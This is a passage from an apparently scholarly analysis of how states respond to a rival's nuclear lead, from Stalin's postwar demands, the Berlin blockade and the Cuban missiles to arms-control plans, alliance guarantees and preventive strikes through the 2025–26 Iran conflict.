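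Avey describes the Soviet probes in Iran and Turkey as limited and quickly reversed, and attributes this caution partly to the American nuclear monopoly. Other scholars think the monopoly encouraged Stalin to take risks. Avey replies that they confuse stubbornness with a willingness to escalate. Refusing to sign a treaty carried little risk of war, but keeping troops in Iran against American opposition might have carried more. The distinction fits Holloway's view that the bomb made Soviet leaders more careful with force and less willing to compromise.

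However, most of these demands were older than the bomb. The State Department's *List of papers* records that Stalin and Churchill discussed the treaty on the Straits at Yalta on 10 February 1945, five months before the first atomic test. Soviet diplomats had been planning since 1944 to ask for one of Italy's former colonies, and they raised the idea with the Americans in June 1945. In London Molotov asked for Tripolitania, in western Libya, and Stalin wanted at least a few Soviet warships to be able to use its ports. "So you do not want to give us even a corner of the Mediterranean?" Molotov asked the British, and he was still pressing the claim the following spring. Stalin would probably have made these claims even if the Manhattan Project had failed.

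Eastern Europe was the large exception to the pattern of short probes, because Stalin never gave it up. Holding the region helped to make up for the American lead by putting more distance and more air defences between Soviet cities and bombers coming from the west, and its mines supplied uranium for the Soviet bomb. But Stalin had reason to want a buffer there even without an atomic threat, because Germany had invaded Russia twice in thirty years. The Red Army had also driven the Germans out of most of the region before anyone had tested an atomic weapon.

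The timing of the tightening of Soviet control also fits poorly with the idea that it was compensation for the bomb. In the autumn of 1945, when the American nuclear monopoly was new, Stalin accepted Truman's proposal that both American and Soviet troops leave Czechoslovakia. Elections in Hungary were rigged in the Communists' favour in August 1947, and the Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia only in February 1948. Both events followed the announcement, in June 1947, of the Marshall Plan, the American programme of economic aid to Europe. Slantchev treats the tightening as a reaction to the plan, which had begun to draw the Czechs towards the West.

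### The Berlin blockade

The Marshall Plan could not succeed without German industry. After the war the four victors each occupied a zone of Germany and a sector of Berlin, which lay 110 miles inside the Soviet zone. Stalin wanted a Germany that was either weak or open to Soviet influence. In February 1948 the United States, Britain and France began meeting in London, without the Soviet Union, to plan a West German government. They agreed on 1 June to create a state with close economic ties to Western Europe.

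Andrei Smirnov of the Soviet Foreign Ministry warned in October 1947 that western Germany "with all its resources" would join an American bloc. On 12 March 1948 he called for measures to "actively disrupt" the Western plans. According to Slantchev, Stalin told the East German Communists that with a joint effort "perhaps we can kick" the Americans out of Berlin.

Soviet troops had begun stopping American and British trains to Berlin in January, on the pretext of checking passengers. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, put armed guards on the trains, and the Soviets switched to delaying them. In March Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, Clay's Soviet counterpart, walked out of the four-power council that governed Germany. The inspections resumed on 1 April. The next day the Soviets stopped three trains, and two turned back rather than be inspected. Clay cancelled his military trains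 and supplied the American garrison by air. He wanted to force a convoy through a checkpoint, but Washington refused because the Soviets could stop it without a fight by blowing up bridges.

The pressure eased in mid-April. By then the Soviet authorities in Germany had told Moscow that the restrictions had dealt "a strong blow" to American and British prestige. They had also learned how the Americans would react.

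On 18 June Clay told the Soviets that the western zones would soon have a new currency. The Soviet Union suspended road traffic to Berlin the next day and cut the railways and waterways on 24 June. The currency prompted the blockade, but the Soviets' target was the planned West German state. On 3 July Sokolovsky told the other military governors that he would discuss traffic only together with the London decisions. A month later Stalin warned the Western ambassadors that once a West German government existed, "there would be nothing left to discuss".

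Stalin stood to gain if the Western powers postponed creating a West German state in order to stay in Berlin. If they left the city instead, the Soviet hold on eastern Germany would be stronger and the United States would be embarrassed in front of its allies.

The Western powers instead supplied their sectors by air, though officials on both sides doubted this could work. The Soviet Union could have stopped the airlift even without shooting, for example by jamming the radars that guided the aircraft. But Soviet officers kept working with Western ones at the Berlin Air Safety Center, which managed the air routes into the city. Soviet crews sometimes shone searchlights at pilots and announced gunnery practice that mostly did not happen. General William Tunner, who commanded the airlift, called most of their actions "silly and childish stunts".

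The blockade on the ground was also incomplete. West Berliners could still buy food and coal from the Soviet zone, legally or on the black market, and some legal trade continued even after a crackdown in late 1948. In October an American intelligence office estimated that trade with the East still met the vast majority of the western sectors' needs. The historian William Stivers argues that the airlift would have failed if the Soviet Union had sealed the city off. The Soviets had economic reasons to let the trade continue and could not have stopped all of it, but Avey is surely right that they could have done much more to restrict it.

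Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 in return for another meeting of foreign ministers on Germany, which was a bad settlement for him. At the meeting the Soviet Union accepted an obligation to keep rail, road and water traffic to Berlin running normally, although before the blockade the Western powers had struggled to justify their right of access. The Western powers still went ahead with creating a West German state. The crisis had also helped bring about NATO, the Western military alliance, which twelve countries founded that April.

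The bomb does little to explain why Stalin began the blockade. Just before it, Molotov said that "if we were to lose in Germany we would have lost the [last] war", and Smirnov's warnings were also about Germany and a Western bloc. The expected power shift came from German recovery, which would worsen the Soviet position every year. Stalin didn't wait for his own bomb, as a simple theory of deterrence might suggest he should have, because the West German state would already exist by the time he had it. The historians Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov do give the American atomic monopoly a part in the motive, because they think it made the loss of western Germany more damaging. But this is their own judgment of Stalin's position, and neither Molotov nor Smirnov made that argument in the remarks that *The Soviet Union versus the United States* quotes.

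The bomb is a better explanation for Stalin's restraint. On 30 June 1948, six days after closing the railways, the Soviet leadership approved new anti-aircraft forces, especially for Moscow. The American B-29s had not yet arrived in Britain, so their arrival cannot have prompted the decision. The archival historian Victor Gobarev thinks the likely reason was fear of an American nuclear attack if the crisis got worse. Earlier that month, the Soviet embassy in Washington had protested about a *Newsweek* article reporting an American general's plan to bomb Soviet cities with atomic weapons.

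The American atomic monopoly probably made Stalin more cautious, but there is too little direct evidence to say by how much. He also had reason to fear American industry and the army the United States could raise, so he might have been almost as careful with an opponent that had no atomic weapons.

### Soviet missiles in Cuba

Khrushchev's decision in May 1962 to station nuclear missiles in Cuba is a much clearer case of a state seeking a base to make up for a technological gap. The Soviet Union had only 36 intercontinental missiles, compared with 203 for the United States, and Khrushchev could no longer hide the gap by bluffing.

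The Soviet Union had plenty of shorter-range missiles, which it had built first to hit the American bases and aircraft carriers around its borders. They could reach the United States from Cuba but not from Soviet territory. By the usual count, the plan to deploy them in Cuba provided for 40 launchers, more than the number of intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had at home. Khrushchev could get a large increase in striking power by moving missiles he already had, without waiting for a new generation of long-range ones.

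Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba. The United States had backed a failed invasion by Cuban exiles in April 1961, and he had reason to expect another attempt. During the crisis, he told colleagues privately that he had meant to deter an American attack on the island, but by then the plan was going wrong and he had a motive to describe it as defensive. Holloway accepts the defence of Cuba as one motive, but infers from the make-up of the force that improving the strategic balance mattered more. The force was to have 50,000 troops, fighters, light bombers, cruise missiles and tactical nuclear weapons, and the plan included a submarine base. Much of this would have been useful against an invasion. Missiles that could reach American cities were less necessary for that, though they might also have made American leaders hesitate.

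The missiles were most vulnerable while Soviet troops were still installing them. Once they were ready to fire, an American attack on them would risk nuclear retaliation, so the United States had a reason to strike quickly, like any state that sees its advantage about to shrink. Khrushchev tried to keep the missiles secret until they were operational, but the Americans discovered the sites on 15 October. President Kennedy's advisers discussed air strikes and an invasion. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles.

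Khrushchev also depended on an ally who was more willing to take risks. On 26 October Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, suggested that the Soviet Union be ready to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike if the United States invaded. Khrushchev answered that this would start a thermonuclear war. He had also written to Kennedy on 26 October that they were pulling on opposite ends of a rope with "the knot of war" in it, and that the knot might soon be too tight to untie.

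On 28 October 1962, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy promised not to invade the island. Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey, which borders the Soviet Union, as long as Khrushchev did not make this public. Khrushchev got some compensation, since the deal protected his ally and removed a nearby American nuclear base, but the American lead in long-range missiles was as large as before.

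Because of the secrecy, the public saw only a Soviet retreat, and the result looked worse for Moscow than it was. In the indictment they prepared in 1964, Khrushchev's colleagues said he had "brought the world to the brink of nuclear war", although almost all of them had supported the decision to send the missiles.

### How to tell compensation from ordinary expansion

Before counting a demand as compensation for a technological gap, a historian should check whether the demand appeared or grew after the gap opened, whether leaders privately gave the gap as a reason, and whether the gain would offset that particular gap. The last check must be strict because almost any territory makes a state a little stronger.

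| Soviet move | Timing | Reasons given in private | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to northern Hokkaido, 1945 | Soon after Hiroshima, but also just as Japan surrendered | In messages to Truman, Russian public opinion | Slight |
| Claim to Tripolitania, 1945–46 | Planned from 1944 | Past American promises and the use of ports | Slight |
| Control of Eastern Europe | Mostly occupied before the bomb; control tightened in 1947–48 | Keeping friendly governments and the leading role in Europe | Some: distance from bombers, and uranium |
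| Berlin blockade, 1948–49 | Days after the currency announcement | The West German state | None |
| Missiles in Cuba, 1962 | After Washington exposed the missile bluff | Defending Cuba | Large and direct |

Only the Cuban case fits this test well, and even there Khrushchev told his colleagues that the missiles were meant to defend the island. The Soviet bid for Hokkaido fits only on timing, which is weak evidence because the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet attack on Japan and the Japanese surrender all happened within ten days.

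The lack of any mention of the bomb in private records is also weaker evidence than it looks. Pechatnov points out that Stalin's exchanges with Molotov in 1945 survive only because the two men were in different cities. They normally settled such matters face to face in the Kremlin and wrote nothing down, so Stalin could have talked about the bomb every day without leaving a record.

An old demand can also become a demand for compensation if a government presses it harder once its rival has the new weapon, or refuses terms it would have accepted before. To show this, a historian would need to know the least the government would have accepted before and after the breakthrough. For the Turkish Straits, that would be the least Stalin would have accepted at Yalta in February 1945 and then in August 1946.

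## Bargaining, an ally's protection and acceptance

A trailing state can try to negotiate away the leader's weapon, rely on a stronger ally for protection, or accept the gap. These responses seldom produce a crisis. In the summer of 1946, Stalin's diplomats in New York were negotiating over the atomic bomb while he was pressing Turkey over the Straits.

### Two plans for the bomb

Bernard Baruch represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. His plan drew on an earlier American study, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and added compulsory inspection and the threat of sanctions, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), presented on 14 June, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material in dangerous quantities. The United States would stop making bombs, give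 up those it had and share all its know-how only after this system was working and punishments for violators were fixed. Under the plan, no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate proposed the reverse order. Under Gromyko's (1946) *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, states would first ban the bomb, then destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect and pass laws against violations within six. A committee would consider how to police the ban, according to the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946).

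| | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | An international authority takes control of uranium and dangerous plants | States outlaw the bomb |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up once controls work | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Inspection | Part of the system from the start | Left to a committee |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Each state punishes its own violators; the veto remains |
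| Who is exposed meanwhile | The Soviet Union | The United States |

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and hand its reactors to an authority that the United States and its friends would probably have dominated. If the Americans then found the controls inadequate, they would still have had their bombs, and the Soviet project would have lost years. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs while the Soviet Union kept its army in Europe and could go on building a bomb in secret. According to OSTI's *International Control*, the Soviet troops in Europe were Washington's reason for refusing to give up the bomb without adequate controls.

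Baruch said that a country giving up a winning weapon needs "more than words to reassure it", and so does a country giving up its chance of getting one. In the bargaining model, a large shift in power is less dangerous if it comes in small steps, and Baruch proposed to move in stages. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes American reductions as keeping pace with the stages of control. But in Baruch's speech, bomb-making would stop and the existing bombs would be disposed of after an "adequate system" was in operation, so the Soviet Union would have made large concessions before receiving the one it most wanted.

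Some of these concessions were also irreversible. If the Soviet Union revealed where its uranium was, it could not make that information secret again. Even if the United States destroyed all its bombs in good faith, it would still know how to build them, so it could rebuild its arsenal faster than the Soviet Union could build its first weapon.

The objections to Gromyko's draft were just as serious. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, pointed out that states had signed a ban on poison gas in 1925 but kept large stocks of it, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from that July. In August Gromyko replied to such criticism that the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated", as another newspaper reported in *Atomic Energy Control*.

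Both the American and Soviet governments wanted more than a deal. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the Soviet plan was meant to seize moral leadership and obscure the question of inspection. He suggested that the United States offer to discuss controls on all weapons, with free inspection of military sites and factories. He thought Moscow would expose its pretensions if it refused.

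Stalin's telegrams show that he and Molotov followed the Baruch Plan talks closely. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. In November Molotov proposed adding international inspection under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and Stalin agreed. But this does not prove that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly while his own bomb project went ahead. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project.

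At the end of December the Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the proposals from taking effect. The Soviet Union had little to offer in the negotiations, because it could only promise not to build a weapon that Washington thought was years away. The first treaty between the two countries to restrict nuclear weapons, the partial test ban of 1963, came when both had large arsenals and each could offer to stop tests that worried the other.

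### The Stockholm Appeal

A trailing state that cannot negotiate the weapon away can still try to make it politically harder to use. In March 1950, seven months after the first Soviet test, the Soviet-backed World Peace Council launched a petition in Stockholm under its president, the French physicist and Communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. The version that the World Committee in Defense of Peace (1950) circulated in the United States demanded a ban on atomic weapons and strict international control. It also called for any government that used them first to be "dealt with as a war criminal". These terms suited the Soviet Union, which had a large army and very few bombs, because they did not condemn a conventional invasion.

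In the earlier invented example, a nuclear strike on a strong opponent was worth 40 to the leading state, which valued the political and other harm at 20. A campaign that raised the harm above 40 would make the strike not worth ordering, without changing either side's arsenal.

The organisers claimed 273,470,566 signatures, which, according to *Stockholm Appeal*, included the whole adult population of the Soviet Union. In Poland they had committees at every level of the state, down to residential blocks, according to Przystanek Historia's *Warsaw event of the communists of the world*. Signatures gathered this way are poor evidence of what people thought. In the West, the campaign's obvious partisanship put off many who might otherwise have agreed with it.

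American officials worried about the political cost of using the bomb. In November 1950 Paul Nitze wrote that a strike on purely military targets in Korea might be effective and kill few civilians. According to *Containing the Atom*, he still advised against it, partly because American troops were fighting there under UN authority. He would have had that reason without any petition. Tannenwald, in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, counts a worldwide grassroots movement and Cold War power politics among the sources of the nuclear taboo, so the Soviet campaign may have contributed to the taboo. But much of that movement came later and arose independently of Moscow.

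### Protection, and the threat to withdraw it

An ally's guarantee can substitute for nuclear weapons if the enemy believes that the ally would fight. By the late 1950s, it was hard to believe that the United States would, because a nuclear strike in defence of West Germany might have led to a Soviet strike on American cities. Lanoszka (2018) argues in *Atomic Assurance* that allies therefore judge the American guarantee mainly by the American troops on their soil. The troops can fight, and an attack on them would almost certainly bring the United States into the war. When an ally expects many of them to leave, it starts to consider getting its own nuclear weapons.

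West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, in return for sovereignty. Two years later, newspapers wrongly reported that deep cuts in American forces were imminent. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government joined France and Italy in a secret project to develop nuclear weapons, which the new French leader, Charles de Gaulle, cancelled in June 1958. When President Kennedy later asked about the 1954 promise, Adenauer said it held as long as "circumstances remain unchanged". In 1969 West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and it ratified the treaty in 1975.

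Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that protection alone did not stop West Germany from seeking nuclear weapons. An ally can never be sure that its protector will stay, so it has reason to want both protection and its own nuclear weapons. The United States had to threaten to abandon West Germany if it pursued them, and promise to keep protecting it if it stopped. Such a threat works best on an ally that could not defend itself alone. In a largely favourable review, *Article Review 50*, Miller (2016) repeats Gerzhoy's count that twelve of twenty-seven states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Several of them had large American garrisons.

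Lanoszka objects that an ally's threat to leave should make the original fear worse. He thinks economic and technological pressure works better, and that domestic politics mattered more than American threats in West Germany's final decision. He also doubts that the country intended to acquire a bomb after 1958.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the ally believes the promise that comes with the threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it sees an 80 per cent chance of American help if it stops its programme and a 20 per cent chance if it continues. Stopping then raises its chance of being defended by 60 percentage points. But if the quarrel has convinced it that the Americans are leaving anyway, the chances may be 30 and 20 per cent, and stopping adds only 10 points. Miller notes that West Germany became interested in nuclear weapons again after President Johnson dropped the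 Multilateral Force, a plan for allies to share control of some nuclear missiles. He asks what a protector has to offer, and why allies start programmes if they can expect to be punished. His answer for West Germany is that the United States had no reputation for enforcing restraint until the 1970s.

South Korea is often cited as a success for American coercion. Between 1974 and 1976, the United States pressed it to abandon its nuclear weapons programme and ratify the NPT. But President Carter planned to withdraw American ground troops, and in 1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist asked the American ambassador for the same "nuclear umbrella" that Japan had. South Korea already had one, and American nuclear weapons were stationed on its soil. Carter eventually dropped the plan, but South Korean violations of nuclear safeguards continued into the early 1980s.

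Japan relied more on reassurance. After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato privately told the American ambassador that it was only common sense to have nuclear weapons if others had them. President Johnson promised him protection in January 1965, and in December 1967 Sato declared that Japan would not make or possess nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. Because the sea separated Japan from the Soviet and Chinese armies, it worried less than West Germany about the number of American soldiers. Lanoszka writes that the Ford administration could have pushed Japan harder for non-proliferation pledges. Many Japanese strongly opposed nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which also contributed to Japan's restraint. As a hedge, Japan kept the ability to enrich uranium and to extract plutonium from used fuel.

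### France

France had the same American guarantee through NATO but still built its own bomb. In 1954 the United States declined to intervene to save the besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, and that December the French government authorised secret work towards a nuclear weapon. During the Suez crisis of 1956 the United States pressed France and Britain to withdraw instead of backing them against Khrushchev's missile threats. French work on the bomb then sped up, and France tested its first one in February 1960. In 1961 de Gaulle asked Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris.

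Doubt about the American guarantee can't fully explain why France built a bomb, because West Germany had similar doubts and was in more danger. De Gaulle also wanted a bomb for France's rank as a great power, and France had made no promise like the German one of 1954. Gerzhoy's condition about dependence also helps explain why the two countries acted differently. American troops in West Germany stood between France and the Soviet army, and the United States could hardly defend West Germany while leaving France open to attack. A threat to abandon France would therefore have been hard to believe.

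### States that stopped or never started

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. (One published summary of the paper gives 16 programmes.) The United Nations has 193 members, so roughly 160 are not known to have explored a programme.

Most of these 160 could not have built a bomb in any reasonable time, so it would be misleading to say they all chose restraint. The number of countries with civil nuclear power gives a rough idea of how many could have built one. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations today, and more than twenty of them have no nuclear weapons. A country that runs a nuclear power station has trained engineers and some, but not all, of the industry it would need to build a bomb. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely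 Lead to Proliferation* (2022) finds that states with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and argues that the programmes also create political obstacles to doing so.

Sweden came closer than most states without nuclear weapons to building them. It was neutral, faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic and had its own uranium. Its defence research institute began studying the bomb soon after Hiroshima, and in 1954 the commander of the armed forces, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons. The military wanted them mainly for use against an invasion fleet and the ports it would need. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's organisation was strongly opposed. In the late 1950s Prime Minister Tage Erlander postponed the decision but allowed research that officials described as protection against nuclear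 attack. Some of that research would also have helped Sweden build a bomb.

The delay gave opponents of a Swedish bomb time to win. A nuclear programme would have taken money from the aircraft and ships that Sweden needed for any smaller war, and many officers lost their enthusiasm once they saw the likely cost. Critics argued that a few bombs would make Sweden a target in a war it might otherwise escape. American reactor fuel was cheap but came with a ban on military use, which made producing plutonium domestically less attractive. Swedish leaders also expected that the United States would not let the Soviet Union take their country, and in 1960 the US government secretly decided to be ready to help Sweden as part of a NATO or UN response to an attack. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and ended its remaining weapons research over the next few years.

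Signing the early Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was weaker evidence that a state accepted going without nuclear weapons than it may seem. According to an essay republished by Bunk, the early treaty was more a signal than a barrier, because it lacked effective verification and states kept expanding their nuclear capabilities without building weapons.

### When these responses are enough

Sweden and Japan could forgo nuclear weapons partly because they expected help from a state that had them. A state's choice depends on both the quality of the guarantee and the danger that led it to seek one. By Lanoszka's count, five of America's fourteen NATO allies had considered nuclear weapons by the 1970s, compared with one of the seven Warsaw Pact members. The United States tended to protect rich and threatened countries, which had more reason and ability than most to consider the bomb, so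 these figures do not show that American guarantees encourage proliferation.

Acceptance is also easier when the gap does not endanger the state's survival. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Even so, his navy was secretly learning to enrich uranium, officially for submarine reactors. Pakistan, by contrast, lost its eastern half in a war with India in December 1971, and its new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, set his scientists to work on a bomb the following month.

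A trailing state also has less reason to tolerate a gap if the leader uses it to extract concessions, as the French thought both superpowers had done at Suez. Some states will accept even harsh terms because they are too weak to fight, so their acceptance does not show that they trust the leader or are content.

The leader's main rival cannot use most of these responses. The Soviet Union in 1945 had no stronger ally to protect it, and a promise of restraint from Washington would have come from the state it feared. China had a patron in the 1950s but lost its help. A great power may accept having fewer weapons than its rival once it can retaliate, but the Soviet Union did not. It kept building after its failure in Cuba, and by the late 1970s it had more nuclear warheads than the United States. Sweden and Japan are therefore poor guides to how the second-strongest state in a capability race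 will behave.

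## Preventive attack and sabotage in the nuclear age

A great power that has no protector and won't accept the gap could try to destroy its rival's programme, but trailing states have seldom done this. Since 1945, most attacks on nuclear programmes, and most serious plans to attack them, have come from states that were ahead and wanted to stop another from catching up.

### The United States and its first nuclear rivals

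General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a "truly realistic" United States would destroy any untrustworthy country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The government did not do this. It had few bombs, feared for Western Europe, and knew little about where the Soviet plants were.

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 made the question of preventive war urgent. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that the idea then had serious advocates inside the American government, who saw nuclear superiority as an asset that would soon be worth much less. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, publicly proposed starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". A week later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter he could destroy the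 Soviet atomic sites in a week. Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

NSC 68, the policy paper of that spring, had already rejected a first strike, partly because most Americans would find it repugnant and partly because atomic bombing alone seemed unlikely to make the Soviet Union surrender. War planners had reached the same judgment about bombing in 1948.

The hydrogen bomb led President Eisenhower to return to the idea of preventive war. In September 1953 he wrote to Secretary of State Dulles that an endless arms race might force the United States to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States consider whether to bring on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway,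 objected strongly. Eisenhower asked his officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins. In August he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war, and around the end of the year he approved a policy that ruled it out.

In the bargaining model, Eisenhower's question is about what share of the prize war would destroy. American planners could reasonably expect to win a war in 1954 and to be in a weaker position to fight one ten years later, but victory would have left them with a wrecked continent.

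China looked like an easier target. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that President Kennedy seriously considered using force, with options that included tactical nuclear weapons and saboteurs from Taiwan. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson use declassified papers to reconstruct the episode. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of the Nationalist leader.

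In April 1964 Robert Johnson of the State Department argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. He thought China would be too weak to use the bomb except in desperation, and that an attack would probably delay it by only a few years. President Johnson's advisers decided in September 1964 to let the test happen unless a war with China began for some other reason. They sounded out the Soviet ambassador, who seemed to take the Chinese bomb for granted. China tested the bomb a month later.

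Even a well-executed attack might have hit the wrong site, because American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium and paid close attention to a suspected reactor at Baotou. The bomb used uranium from the plant at Lanzhou. The forecast that a Chinese bomb would be intolerable also proved wrong, since President Richard Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test.

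### Moscow's hints in 1969

By 1969 China had a hydrogen bomb but hardly any means of delivering one to Moscow. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March and August. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear facilities. In September a journalist with close ties to the Soviet government wrote in a London newspaper that such an attack was possible.

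Six years earlier the Americans had asked Moscow almost the same question. This time Nixon did not want China crushed, and his government made its concern known. Fuhrmann treats the Soviet interest in a strike as serious, though the hints may also have been meant to frighten China into negotiating. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport on 11 September and border talks opened in October, so if that was the aim, the threat worked. But it also gave Mao a strong reason to improve relations with the United States.

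Other states that were ahead planned strikes and then held back. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant, but the United States refused. Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor site. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that the administration had been "prepared to risk a war". North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, so it was a conventional counterweight, as the Red Army had been in Europe. A deal that October froze the North Korean plutonium programme for some years, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

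### Israel's strikes and the war with Iran

Israel has been more willing to attack. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun to operate. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Menachem Begin, the prime minister, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs". Osirak was officially civilian and subject to international inspection, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

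In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was secretly building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel carried out the bombing itself that September. Few governments complained, and neither Israel nor Syria said much about what had been there. Israel's silence probably made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

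States can start preventive wars over weapons programmes that do not exist. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, largely because they thought it was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme. In the earlier model, a state that fights once it thinks a breakthrough is 42 per cent likely will often be wrong, and in Iraq such a mistake led to a full-scale war.

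Iran's nuclear program was a much harder target than Osirak because it had several large sites, some deep underground. According to USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran’s Nuclear Advances*, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon as of September 2024, though its activities had put it in a better position to do so. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The fighting lasted twelve days. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again, mainly to destroy Iran's conventional forces and arms industry. The opening strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader.

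A truce began on 7 April 2026. In June the United States and Iran reached a preliminary agreement under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver, according to the Associated Press's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The agreement soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz, as the Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports. More than a decade earlier, Fuhrmann had listed closure of the strait among the likely consequences of bombing Iran. The United States reimposed a naval blockade in July, and by late November Iran was attacking merchant ships in the strait while American aircraft struck its missile sites almost every other day. The war has killed at least 8,000 people, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after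 US-Israeli attacks*.

More strikes are possible. In early December President Trump said that he no longer wanted a deal, and that if the United States attacked again its target would be Pickaxe Mountain, where American officials think Iran has a nuclear site (An ninh Thủ đô's *Ông Trump tuyên bố không tìm kiếm thỏa thuận*). *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates* (Swan, Schmitt and Bergman) reports that Israel's caretaker prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was privately pressing for a much wider campaign, but Trump had not decided.

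### Attacks by states that were behind

Britain and the United States feared during the Second World War that Germany would get an atomic bomb first. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and German physicists had chosen heavy water to control the reaction in their experimental reactors. Their only large source was the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway, a rare example of a single target on which a whole programme seemed to depend.

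A British commando raid on the heavy-water plant in Norway failed in 1942. Norwegian saboteurs trained in Britain wrecked its equipment in February 1943, but the Germans had it running again within months. American bombers hit the plant that November, and the Germans decided to move the remaining heavy water to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing Norwegian passengers as well as Germans.

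The Allies wrongly believed they were behind Germany in the race for a bomb. By the summer of 1942, German officials had concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war and had left the physicists with a modest reactor project. The Americans confirmed this only in late 1944, when a scientific mission captured German papers in Strasbourg. Because the Allies were already fighting Germany, an unnecessary raid could not start a war. It could still kill people, but the Allies accepted that risk because a German bomb would have been a catastrophe.

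Egypt had a similar fear in peacetime. In December 1960 the world learned that Israel was building a reactor at Dimona with French help. President Nasser said within days that Egypt would have to attack "the base of aggression" if Israel started making a bomb, and he threatened preventive war again in 1966. For years he did not act on these threats. Much of his army was fighting in Yemen, and American officials who had visited Dimona passed on reassuring reports.

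In May 1967 Nasser moved his army into the Sinai, and Egyptian aircraft twice flew over Israel's reactor at Dimona. Fuhrmann lists an Egyptian plan to destroy the reactor during this crisis, possibly with Soviet help. By most accounts, Nasser cancelled an air attack on Israel in late May after warnings from Washington and Moscow. On 5 June Israel struck first and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground.

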